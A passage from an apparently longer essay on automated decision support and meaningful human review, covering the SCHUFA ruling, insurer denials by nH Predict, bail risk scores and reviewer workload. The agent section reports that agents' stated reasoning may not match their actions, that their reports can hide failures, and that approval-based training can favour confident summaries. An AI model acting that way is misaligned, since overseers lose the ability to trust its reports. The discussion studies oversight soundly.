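A scale like this describes how a system is built, but people may use the system quite differently. A caseworker can't weigh the mother's phone call if a list of facts omits it, even though such a list seems the most open form of help. A prediction doesn't include a recommendation, but it in effect decides the case if the office refuses everyone who scores above 70%. Europe's highest court had to decide how the law should treat a prediction used in roughly this way.

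### A credit score that counted as a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay and sells the scores to lenders and other businesses. It assumes that a person will behave much as people with similar characteristics have behaved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculates scores. It would not disclose the factors or how much each one counted, because it regarded them as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

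OQ complained to the data protection regulator in Hesse, which rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the CJEU had never interpreted Article 22 before.

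Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The CJEU reads it as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. It applies when three conditions hold together:

1. There is a decision.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The prohibition has three exceptions. An automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

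SCHUFA argued that it made no decision. The CJEU held that the term "decision", which the GDPR does not define, is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's ability to pay. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the score played a "determining role", the CJEU held that producing it was itself an automated decision.

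The judges also noted that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, because it would not have made an automated decision. The bank might have to give OQ that explanation, but it generally wouldn't have the information. The judges warned that companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the work this way.

The case therefore stays within Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the refusal, provided she draws strongly on the score. This makes the ruling important for decision support generally, although its reach is uncertain. The CJEU set no percentage for "strongly", and it accepted the Wiesbaden court's finding about refusals without testing it. It also stressed that three parties were involved. A benefits department that builds its own software holds both the factors and the file, so the gap in OQ's protection would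 not arise in the same way.

Agreement with a score is also ambiguous. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be copying the score, or they may have read the applications and found the same problems. To find out, the bank could have them decide the same applications without the scores. If they still refused 95, the score would be adding little. If they refused only 60, it would be determining many of the results. That wouldn't show those results were wrong, because the score may contain information the staff lack.

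DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner issued an opinion on its wider relevance, noting that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do preparatory work for decisions. A department that calls its software an assistant would still need to show what its caseworkers added to the decision.

The judgment sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court without making credit scoring illegal. That court had to decide whether a German statute on scoring could serve as the legal authorisation that Article 22 requires. It had serious doubts, partly because the statute regulates the use of a score but not its creation.

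### What reviewers have to be able to do

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a court case in which Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of the four, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. It had therefore failed to prove two of the four conditions above, that reviewers can get other information and that they can change the result.

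The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. At present, a company that says automation was necessary for a contract may face the objection that a human could have done the job equally well. Turki explains that, under the proposal, this possibility alone would no longer show that automation was unnecessary.

Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to four past workplace cases for the European Trade Union Institute. They concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have argued that its contract with the drivers required automated fraud detection. Another amendment could let employers resist workers' requests for personal data for purposes such as collecting evidence for a dispute. That would make it harder for a driver to learn the reasons for a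 decision. The institute is a trade union body, and the researchers were predicting how courts would interpret rules that no court has yet applied. The Commission presents the package as simplification and estimates that it will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

The campaign network European Digital Rights, EDRi (2026), objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seemed to share some of that concern early on, as their first draft compromise appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed their negotiating position on the data protection rules on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). In mid-November, Turki reported that the European Parliament was still discussing the package, so the existing Article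 22 continued to apply.

### A predicted stay of 16.6 days

US insurers' use of predictions has raised the same issue in medical care. Casey Ross and Bob Herman's *Denied by AI* (2023), an investigation for the health news site STAT, opens with Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin who had shattered her shoulder and was allergic to pain medicine. In 2019, software called nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying.

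Medical notes from the time showed that Walter was in severe pain and could not dress or use the toilet without help. She spent her life savings on her care and then enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision speculative at best and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

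An estimate like Walter's is based on what happened to earlier patients, and it can be accurate on average but wrong for many individuals. Suppose five similar patients needed 9, 12, 15, 20 and 27 days. The average is 16.6. An insurer that stopped paying for all five on the 17th day would cut two of them off too early, even though the prediction contained no mistake. The figure might help a nursing home plan for a walking frame and a visit from a nurse, but it doesn't show whether a particular woman can dress herself.

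On paper, the estimate was decision support, with two humans in the loop before the payments stopped. In the process that STAT described, a care coordinator compared the patient's progress with the estimate, and a physician employed as a medical director signed off on a denial.

In November 2023, STAT reported on pressure on staff at UnitedHealth Group, which had bought naviHealth, the company behind the software. Managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and later narrowed the target to 1%. For a prediction of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If managers applied the target to an average across many patients, a coordinator could allow one patient an extra week, but would then have to find others who could leave early.

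Such a target makes it risky for the coordinator to disagree with the estimate, so the estimate was no longer just advice. The physician could still formally change the result, but he would see a file that a colleague with a target had prepared, and he would need time to look beyond it. Walter's case is weaker evidence about the targets, because her stay came years before the targets that STAT reported and a different insurer refused to pay.

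UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company describes it as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and says that physicians decide on coverage using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. SCHUFA similarly said that its customers make the decisions. Physicians may sign every coverage decision, but that does not show how much the estimate determines what they decide. Useful evidence would include how often physicians approved stays well beyond the estimate and how many stays ended within a day of it.

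Families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. If both figures are right, about 20 of every 10,000 denials were appealed and at least 18 of those were reversed, so appeals corrected very few denials. The other 9,980 may have been wrong just as often, or much less often, since people probably appeal when they have a strong case.

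In February 2025 the judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The families argue that their policies promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions, but that software in effect made them. The judge did not decide whether this was true.

### Fifty seconds each

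Nobody has to set a target for a review to become a formality. A long enough queue has the same effect. Suppose software produces 2,000 recommendations a day, and four reviewers work seven hours each without a break:

4 reviewers × 7 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 2,000 recommendations = 50.4 seconds each.

If reading a letter and checking it against the file takes three minutes, the four reviewers can properly examine 560 cases a day. The other 1,440 would have to wait or go through unread. Examining all 2,000 would take 15 reviewers.

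Disagreeing with recommendations leaves reviewers even less time. If each rejection requires a ten-minute form, it uses up the time for about 12 other cases. A conscientious reviewer who rejects ten recommendations falls 100 minutes behind, which gives her a reason to accept more of them even if nobody threatens her.

The office would do better to spend more time on some cases than on others. If a glance takes 20 seconds and a full check takes three minutes, the four reviewers could fully check 380 cases and glance at the other 1,620. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a full check catches 80% of errors and a glance catches 10%.

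| How the office reviews the queue | Full checks | Errors caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four reviewers glance at everything | 0 | 10 |
| Four reviewers fully check 380 random cases | 380 | 23 |
| Four reviewers fully check 380 cases that include 60 of the errors | 380 | 52 |
| Fifteen reviewers fully check everything | 2,000 | 80 |

Choosing the right cases to check closely more than doubles the number of errors that the same staff catch. It also means that whatever sorts the queue decides which cases those are. If the software that made the recommendations also sorts the queue, staff will probably only glance at the mistakes it made with high confidence, so the office also needs random checks like those in German tax offices.

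The worst arrangement is a button that approves a whole page of suggestions at once. An official could use it to approve 500 refusals in a second, and the record would name a person as having approved each one. The office would comply with a rule that a human must approve every decision, even though the machine had in effect decided each family's case.

### Agents that act between approvals

An AI agent adds to the problem because it takes many steps before anyone sees a result. Suppose a department gives an agent the mother's file. The agent finds the payment history, summarises her letter, searches for the relevant guidance, estimates what she can afford, compares the case with earlier ones and drafts a refusal. It then asks the caseworker for permission to send the refusal. If the summary leaves out her phone call, every later step goes wrong because of a choice the caseworker never saw.

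Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent takes 20 steps to produce a draft and gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of its drafts will contain at least one mistake.

The obvious remedy, asking for approval at every step, makes the queue longer. If each of the 2,000 cases produced ten requests for approval, the four reviewers would have about five seconds for each request. People who have to keep approving requests so that the agent can continue tend to stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

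Even a careful reviewer has a hard job, because she has to follow the agent's plan, the tools it uses, the information it passes between them and the text it produces, often faster than she can read. The agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and its reports can conceal failures. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced software developers cope by assuming that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. A caseworker might similarly assume that a letter applies the guidance correctly because it cites the right paragraph.

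Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It extends an argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. The claim takes the worry about deskilling further, because even people still formally in charge would lose skill and attention while watching the machine.

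Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make the agent worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approval. A tired reviewer approves fluent, confident summaries quickly, and if the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour such summaries. This can happen without anyone intending it if approval is easier to measure than careful scrutiny.

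The paper takes a position on existing research and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence is developers' own accounts of losing concentration. It also cites, as initial evidence, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with LLMs. This evidence makes it plausible that supervising agents wears people down, but it doesn't establish how much, or whether a caseworker would lose her judgement at the same rate as a programmer.

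The proposed remedies are easier to assess because an office could try them. The caseworker could record her own view of the mother's request before seeing the agent's, so that the recommendation doesn't anchor her. The department could define which actions the agent may take alone. For example, the agent might look up payments and do sums, but have to stop before it contacts the mother or starts to recover money. The department could also keep people who benefit from quick approvals from reviewing cases, and drop targets that reward volume.

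Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewing related actions in batches. Instead of being interrupted ten times, the caseworker would review everything the agent had done on one file together, with the changes marked, and could judge how the steps fit together. This is quite different from approving 500 families at once, but it helps only if she has more than 50 seconds for the review and can open the original letter as well as the summary.

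One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that she is expected to authorise. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but explanations can be wrong and people seldom read them closely, so a longer log won't help a tired reviewer much.

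A stronger objection is that agents may become reliable enough to need little supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this yet and that flexible systems serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of the time. Their answer is more convincing for waivers, which have no agreed correct result, than for calculations. If an agent calculated repayments with fewer mistakes than any reviewer could find, the department could reasonably stop checking each one.

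An office can also measure its reviewers by planting errors. Suppose it slips 20 clearly wrong recommendations into the queue, with a safeguard so that none takes effect, and the reviewers catch 12. The office then has some reason to think they miss about 40% of similar real errors. They probably miss subtle errors more often, since planted ones have to be clear enough for everyone to agree that they are wrong. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such checks are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge staff. A reviewer who fears a bad score might reject sound recommendations to be safe, so the office would also need to count those rejections.

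## Whether machine advice improves human decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the person can go home until the trial. She can release him on a promise to return or demand money bail, a sum he must first deposit with the court. If he can't find the money, he stays in jail. Releasing him may endanger other people, but if he is kept in jail, he may lose his job before anyone has proved he did anything wrong.

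*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that judges set bail within minutes. The law requires them to set the lowest bail that will bring the person back to court and keep the public safe, but it doesn't specify how much danger justifies how much lost liberty, so the decision is a complex moral one. Many courts give the judge a computer's estimate of the risk and leave the decision to her. Bail is a better test of this kind of decision support than a benefits waiver would be, because researchers can check part of the answer by seeing whether a released person commits a crime or misses a court date.

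### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a judge sets bail that a man can't pay, and he spends four months in jail. Nobody will ever know whether he would have robbed someone or gone to work every morning if he had been free. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision selects which outcomes they can observe.

D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem when, as a student, he helped a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. When the officer refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record, so the data could show that the software was too strict but not that it was too lenient.

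Researchers cannot safely assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people of the same age and with the same criminal record, because judges notice things that the records omit. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, gives expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. If a judge jails a man with the tattoo and releases one without it, the two men differ even though their files match.

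A randomised trial avoids much of the difficulty. Suppose a court randomly divides 2,000 arrested people into two groups and shows the judge a computer's advice for only one group. About the same number in each group, say 700, would stay out of trouble if released, although nobody knows this number. Without advice, the judge releases 600 of these 700 people and unnecessarily demands bail from the other 100. With advice, she releases 620 and unnecessarily demands bail from 80.

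The advice has prevented 20 false alarms, and that figure would be the same if the hidden number were 750. Researchers can count the misses, people who reoffend after release, from the records. They can therefore calculate how much the advice changes the judge's total number of errors, even though they don't know the total.

### The Dane County trial

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the trial as the first randomised test of risk scores in real judicial decisions.

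The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine factors drawn mainly from the person's criminal history. Age is the only demographic factor, so race and gender are excluded. The score rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime on six levels each, and includes a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. A fixed formula combines these results with local considerations, such as the county's resources, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail. Producing the recommendation is routine, but choosing the formula required someone to decide how much risk the county should tolerate.

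The judge saw the score and the recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases and decided another 943 without them. These counts come from an earlier draft with the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).

| Judge's decision and score's recommendation | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
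| Judge signature bond, score cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge cash bail, score signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers found no statistically significant change in the judge's misses, false alarms or total errors, and their estimates were fairly precise.

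The judge demanded cash bail almost equally often in both groups, in 25.2% of cases without the score and 25.6% with it. The score seems to have had more effect on which defendants had to pay than on how many. If so, the decisions that changed because of the score were no better than the ones the judge would have made without it.

These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method. The main outcome is also an imperfect measure of crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes go unreported and that the number recorded depends partly on police resources. Someone who lives on a heavily patrolled street may appear more dangerous than an equally law-abiding person elsewhere.

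### What the score would have done alone

The county never let the score decide alone, but the records still limit how well it could have done. In 943 cases, the judge did not see the score. In 195 of these, she released someone for whom it recommended cash bail, so the records show what happened next. If 49 of these people reoffended, following the score would have avoided 49 misses and caused 146 false alarms. The 49 is an invented number, but it is close to the 25% rate of new crime across the whole trial.

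In another 89 cases, the judge required cash bail but the recommendation based on the score was a signature bond. Nobody knows what these people would have done on a signature bond, so a researcher can only work out the two extremes.

| If the score had decided | Misses | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 89 would have reoffended | 49 fewer | 57 more | 8 more |
| All of the 89 would have reoffended | 40 more | 146 more | 186 more |

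Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range by using both groups, but their results follow a similar pattern. The score alone would clearly have caused more false alarms than the judge, but it could have caused either more or fewer misses. They describe the score as less accurate than the judge, although the evidence for all arrested people together is clear only for false alarms. Among non-white people, the score's total error rate was also significantly higher.

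The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open LLM from 2024, to make the same decisions using the information that goes into the score. Its decisions also required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge's did. This is a limited test of LLMs, because the model was given a short list of characteristics and nothing from the hearing. A newer model with access to the police report and the defence lawyer's arguments might do better or worse. The same method could test such a model on recorded cases without using its output to decide any of them.

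The score might still help in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a rule to decide when the judge should see it. The best one they found would show it only for people with fairly high scores and a flag for violence, and would reduce the error rate by only about one percentage point.

### How bad is a false alarm?

Whether a harsher decision maker is a worse one depends on how a false alarm compares with a miss. Ben-Michael and colleagues combine the two in a formula:

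R = p₁₀ + ℓ₀₁ × p₀₁

p₁₀ is the share of cases that end in a miss, and p₀₁ is the share that end in a false alarm. The weight ℓ₀₁ is the loss from a false alarm when the loss from a miss is set to 1. R is the total loss, so lower is better. A weight of 0.5 means that one miss counts as much as two false alarms, and a weight of 2 means the reverse.

In an invented example, a judge decides 100 cases with 12 misses and 10 false alarms. Deciding the same cases by score alone gives 6 misses and 20 false alarms.

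| Weight of a false alarm | Judge's loss | Score's loss | Better decision maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14.5 | 11 | Score |
| 0.5 | 17 | 16 | Score |
| 0.6 | 18 | 18 | Neither |
| 1 | 22 | 26 | Judge |
| 2 | 32 | 46 | Judge |

The facts are the same in every row. A resident who has been robbed might choose 0.25 and prefer the score, while a man who once lost his job over an unnecessary week in jail might choose 2 and prefer the judge. More data about the 100 cases would not settle their disagreement.

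In Dane County, the researchers weighted a false alarm at between 0.01 and 100 times as much as a miss, and the score was not clearly better than the judge at any weight. For new crimes, the judge was clearly better when a false alarm counted at least 1.78 times as much as a miss. Below that, it was unclear from the data which was better. In the draft, the threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and only 0.35 for new violent crimes. Violent crimes occurred in only 5% of cases, so a harsh recommendation would mostly affect people who were not going to commit one.

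The threshold for violence still leaves room for disagreement. Someone might think that one violent crime is as bad as ten unnecessary demands for bail, which implies a weight of 0.1. At that weight, the trial's results are inconclusive.

Judges rarely have to state their weight, and they may feel pressure to set it low. D'Amour notes that the two kinds of error can harm different people. In his example, a lender loses money when a borrower defaults, and the loss appears in its accounts, but turning away a reliable borrower leaves no trace. Similarly, a newspaper can report a robbery by someone a judge released, but not the ordinary months that a jailed man would have spent at home.

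The formula also relies on moral assumptions. In the version used for the trial, demanding bail counts as correct if the person would otherwise have reoffended, even if the crime would have been shoplifting and he loses his flat while in jail. It also counts as correct if he pays the bail and still reoffends. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both options, but accounting for this would require stronger assumptions.

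### Judges who overrule the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about judges. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail cases. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

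Judges who receive an algorithm's advice decide differently from the algorithm only when they override it. If their overrides make the results worse, they must do worse overall than the algorithm would alone, in the same court and on the same measure. The conflict must therefore come from differences in the courts, the algorithms or the measures.

The measures do differ. Ben-Michael and colleagues count false alarms as well as misses. According to their draft, Angelova and colleagues look at the rate of misconduct among released defendants. An algorithm can lower that rate simply by releasing fewer people. Suppose 25 of 100 people would reoffend if released:

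| | Released | Reoffend after release | Misconduct among released | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 60 | 6 | 10% | 21 | 27 |
| Judge | 75 | 12 | 16% | 12 | 24 |

The algorithm does better on misconduct, but the judge makes fewer errors. Researchers can remove the algorithm's advantage by having it release as many people as the judge does. This tests how well it ranks people by risk, whereas the Dane County comparison also tests the county's threshold for recommending cash bail instead of a signature bond. A score could rank people better than most judges do and still recommend cash bail too often, which would be consistent with both findings.

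The studies also have different designs. The Dane County study randomized whether the judge saw the score. Angelova and colleagues relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, and on some judges being more lenient than others. When a lenient judge releases the kind of person a strict judge would jail, the outcome helps show what the strict judge's decisions prevented. Their data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They also compared judges with each other, whereas the Dane County results are averages that could hide a few very good or very bad decision makers.

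Neither study gives much support to the idea that letting people override a machine is enough to correct its mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the judge did not reliably override the score in the right cases. But the successful 10% show that some people can add something valuable, and how they do it matters to anyone designing a decision support system.

Angelova and colleagues suggest that the better judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and reacted less strongly to striking events. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult, while the others were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this did little to predict whether they would misbehave. An out-of-state address may feel like a warning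 sign because it is easy to imagine the person driving home and never coming back.

With only 62 judges, the best 10% is about six people, and a few might look good through luck alone. But luck wouldn't explain why they also used different information. A court could test whether luck was the cause by identifying its best judges from one year's cases and checking whether they still did better than the algorithm the next year. If they did, it could train the others to look for the same facts or ask for a second opinion on their overrides.

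Parole provides another example of useful overrides. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied officers who could override an algorithm's recommendation on how closely to supervise people after prison. When officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, reoffending consistently fell. The officers may have recognised danger that the algorithm missed. But closer supervision might have reduced reoffending for almost anyone, even people the officers were wrong to select. Closer supervision also takes away some of a person's freedom, so applying the bail formula here would require a value for the harm of supervising someone who did not need it.

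### Advice can change more than the prediction

A judge who sees "low risk: release" gets both an estimate of how dangerous the person is and a recommendation about what to do. Albright separated the effects of the two using a change in Kentucky's bail policy. Judges there already had access to a computer's risk predictions. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for people at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same.

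Lenient decisions increased by about 50% in the low-risk and moderate-risk cases that received the recommendation, compared with high-risk cases, which did not. The recommendation should have made no difference if recommendations affected judges only by informing them about risk. Some of the increase could have come from the policy's other requirement, that judges consider the predictions, but Albright estimated that judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases.

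After allowing for this, Albright concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, those near the line between moderate and high risk. If judges had previously been lenient in 30 of every 100 such cases, they would now be lenient in about 39 to 42. Albright also looked at people facing minor charges who had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. Judges could already see that these people were low risk, so the prediction gave them almost no new information, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

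Albright argues that the recommendation reduced judges' exposure to blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a robbery, people will blame her, but she can share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation if she followed it. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may also have read the policy as a sign of what the state expected, or found it easier to agree than to think through a borderline case in a few minutes.

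If the explanation is right, it complicates the argument that humans should make decisions because they can be held accountable. The judge would still decide, but the recommendation would affect her decision partly by making her feel less answerable for it. This could help or harm the people she judges. If fear of blame had made her too strict, a recommendation to release would make it easier for her to release people she already thought were safe. But a recommendation to demand bail could also shield her from blame when she was too strict.

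Advice can also change how much a decision maker cares about risk. Suppose a judge usually demands bail when she thinks the chance of a new crime is above 40%. After a month of seeing risk scores at the top of every file, she starts demanding it above 30%. A man whose risk she puts at 35% now has to pay, although neither the facts nor her estimate has changed. This could happen even if her predictions had become more accurate.

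Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) tested for such a shift in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Distort Human Decision-Making in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. They asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans. In the pretrial task, seeing a risk assessment made participants respond more strongly to increases in risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, seeing one made participants more cautious and reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%.

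The participants were not judges or officials, and nobody went to jail because of their answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real court. The experiment still shows why better predictions may not lead to better decisions, and it fits Solove and Matsumi's warning about relying too much on what can be counted.

### The wider evidence on courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people often confuse: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A tool that predicts well may still predict no better than judges, and one that predicts better than judges may still not improve their decisions.

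Pretrial risk tools have some predictive power. In one systematic review, six of them scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure called the area under the curve. This is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who later misbehaves than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. At 0.7, the tool puts about three in ten such pairs in the wrong order.

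The evidence on whether machine advice improves human decisions is mixed. In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on bail cases and simulated its decisions. They estimated that it could reduce crime, mostly missed court appearances, by up to 24.7%, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. The judges released defendants with a 75% risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They often judged how dangerous people were by the seriousness of the current charge.

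Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what the judges would do, and its decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges' decisions did. This suggests that the judges had useful knowledge but applied it inconsistently. The model kept the consistent patterns in their decisions and left out much of what varied from one hearing to another, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner. But these gains are simulated, and a real judge could overrule the algorithm in the cases where it would help.

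Research on the third question finds much smaller effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which the tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending, but more than half had a serious risk of bias. Their review does not discuss Albright's study, which found a large effect on marginal cases. A new recommendation backed by state policy may influence judges more than a score they can easily ignore.

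Advice has little effect if people distrust it. In one laboratory experiment covered by the review, participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. Judges in Virginia received a tool to help them decide who could avoid prison, but its influence on sentences declined over time. The judges also tended to depart from its advice by giving Black defendants longer sentences, which suggests that some overrides reflected prejudice rather than considered distrust of the tool.

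Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in this evidence that judges rely too heavily on algorithms, and they think it should ease fears of automation bias. This seems reasonable for judges, who can disagree with an algorithm without a manager counting how often they do. The evidence is weaker for a care coordinator with a target for following a computer's estimate, or a caseworker with 50 seconds for each file. The tools in most of these studies also produced simple scores, and an LLM that explains its recommendation in fluent prose might be harder to dismiss.

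### When people and machines do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found a pattern similar to the one in courts. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. For example, if people get 80% of cases right and the AI gets 90%, the two together might get 86%.

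When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. One possible reason is that people know when to ignore advice only if they understand the task better than the adviser does. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, such as text or images.

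Current models are more capable than those in the experiments, so AI is now likely to outperform people in more tasks. If the same pattern holds, involving a human will reduce accuracy in more of them. This is a serious objection to keeping people in charge where only accuracy matters. It is less decisive for bail, because accuracy covers only the prediction, and a court that let the most accurate predictor decide would still have to choose how many harmless people it was willing to jail.

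Seeing advice before making a judgment may also make its errors harder to correct. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) describes two experiments on legal judgments based on testimony. When the AI was wrong, participants who judged the case before seeing its assessment were more accurate than those who saw the assessment first. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment before judging appeared to help in the first experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second, which was larger and used a more sensitive scale.

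This supports the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues that people record their own view before seeing an agent's. A judge could write down "release" or "bail" before opening the score, and the court would have a record of every case in which the score changed her mind. If she moved towards the score mostly when it was wrong, the court would have good reason to stop showing it to her. Judging first takes longer, though, and a court that bought the software to get through more hearings might not give her the time.

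## Chatbots asked for moral advice

Someone who asks a chatbot for moral advice can describe any problem and gets several paragraphs in reply, and usually nobody checks how things turned out. A judge using a risk score sees only a few figures about one kind of danger, and a court can later check whether the person she released came back.

Suppose a woman's father is 84 and lives alone. He has fallen twice this winter and sometimes forgets his tablets, but he has told her he never wants to live in a care home. She lives an hour away, with two teenagers and a full-time job, and she is worn out. She describes all this to a chatbot and asks whether she should move him into care.

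By the four conditions for advice, she is freer than a caseworker whose screen shows "refuse". She can ask the chatbot for its reasons, ring the doctor, ignore the reply without explaining herself to anyone, and do something else. But she may not want to disagree, because a confident and sympathetic answer would let her stop worrying and go to bed.

### Verdicts, considerations and questions

The chatbot could give her a verdict, telling her to move him because his safety matters most. It could list considerations, such as his wish to stay, the chance of a worse fall, her own health, and whether carers could visit four times a day. Or it could ask her questions, such as what exactly he dislikes about care homes and what she would want her own children to do. Philosophers call this last kind of adviser Socratic, after Socrates, who taught by asking questions.

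When a woman asks a chatbot whether a relative should move to a care home, a question leaves her the most to work out for herself, followed by a list of considerations and then a verdict. But a question or a list can also steer her, depending on the wording. "How would you feel if he fell and nobody found him until morning?" pushes her towards the care home, as does a list with six risks of staying and one risk of moving.

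The idea of software as a moral adviser is older than today's chatbots. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, start from the ways people fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment may want to recycle a cup but not know what it is made of or where a particular bin's contents end up. People also let fear or prejudice distort their judgements, and sometimes they judge well but fail to act.

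Giubilini and Savulescu model their software adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can keep all of them in mind at once, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion about it and is always consistent. Firth used this observer to explain what moral statements mean. Giubilini and Savulescu want software that comes closer to this ideal than people can, but their adviser would take its principles from the user, whereas Firth's observer gives everyone the same answer. All its advice would therefore have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

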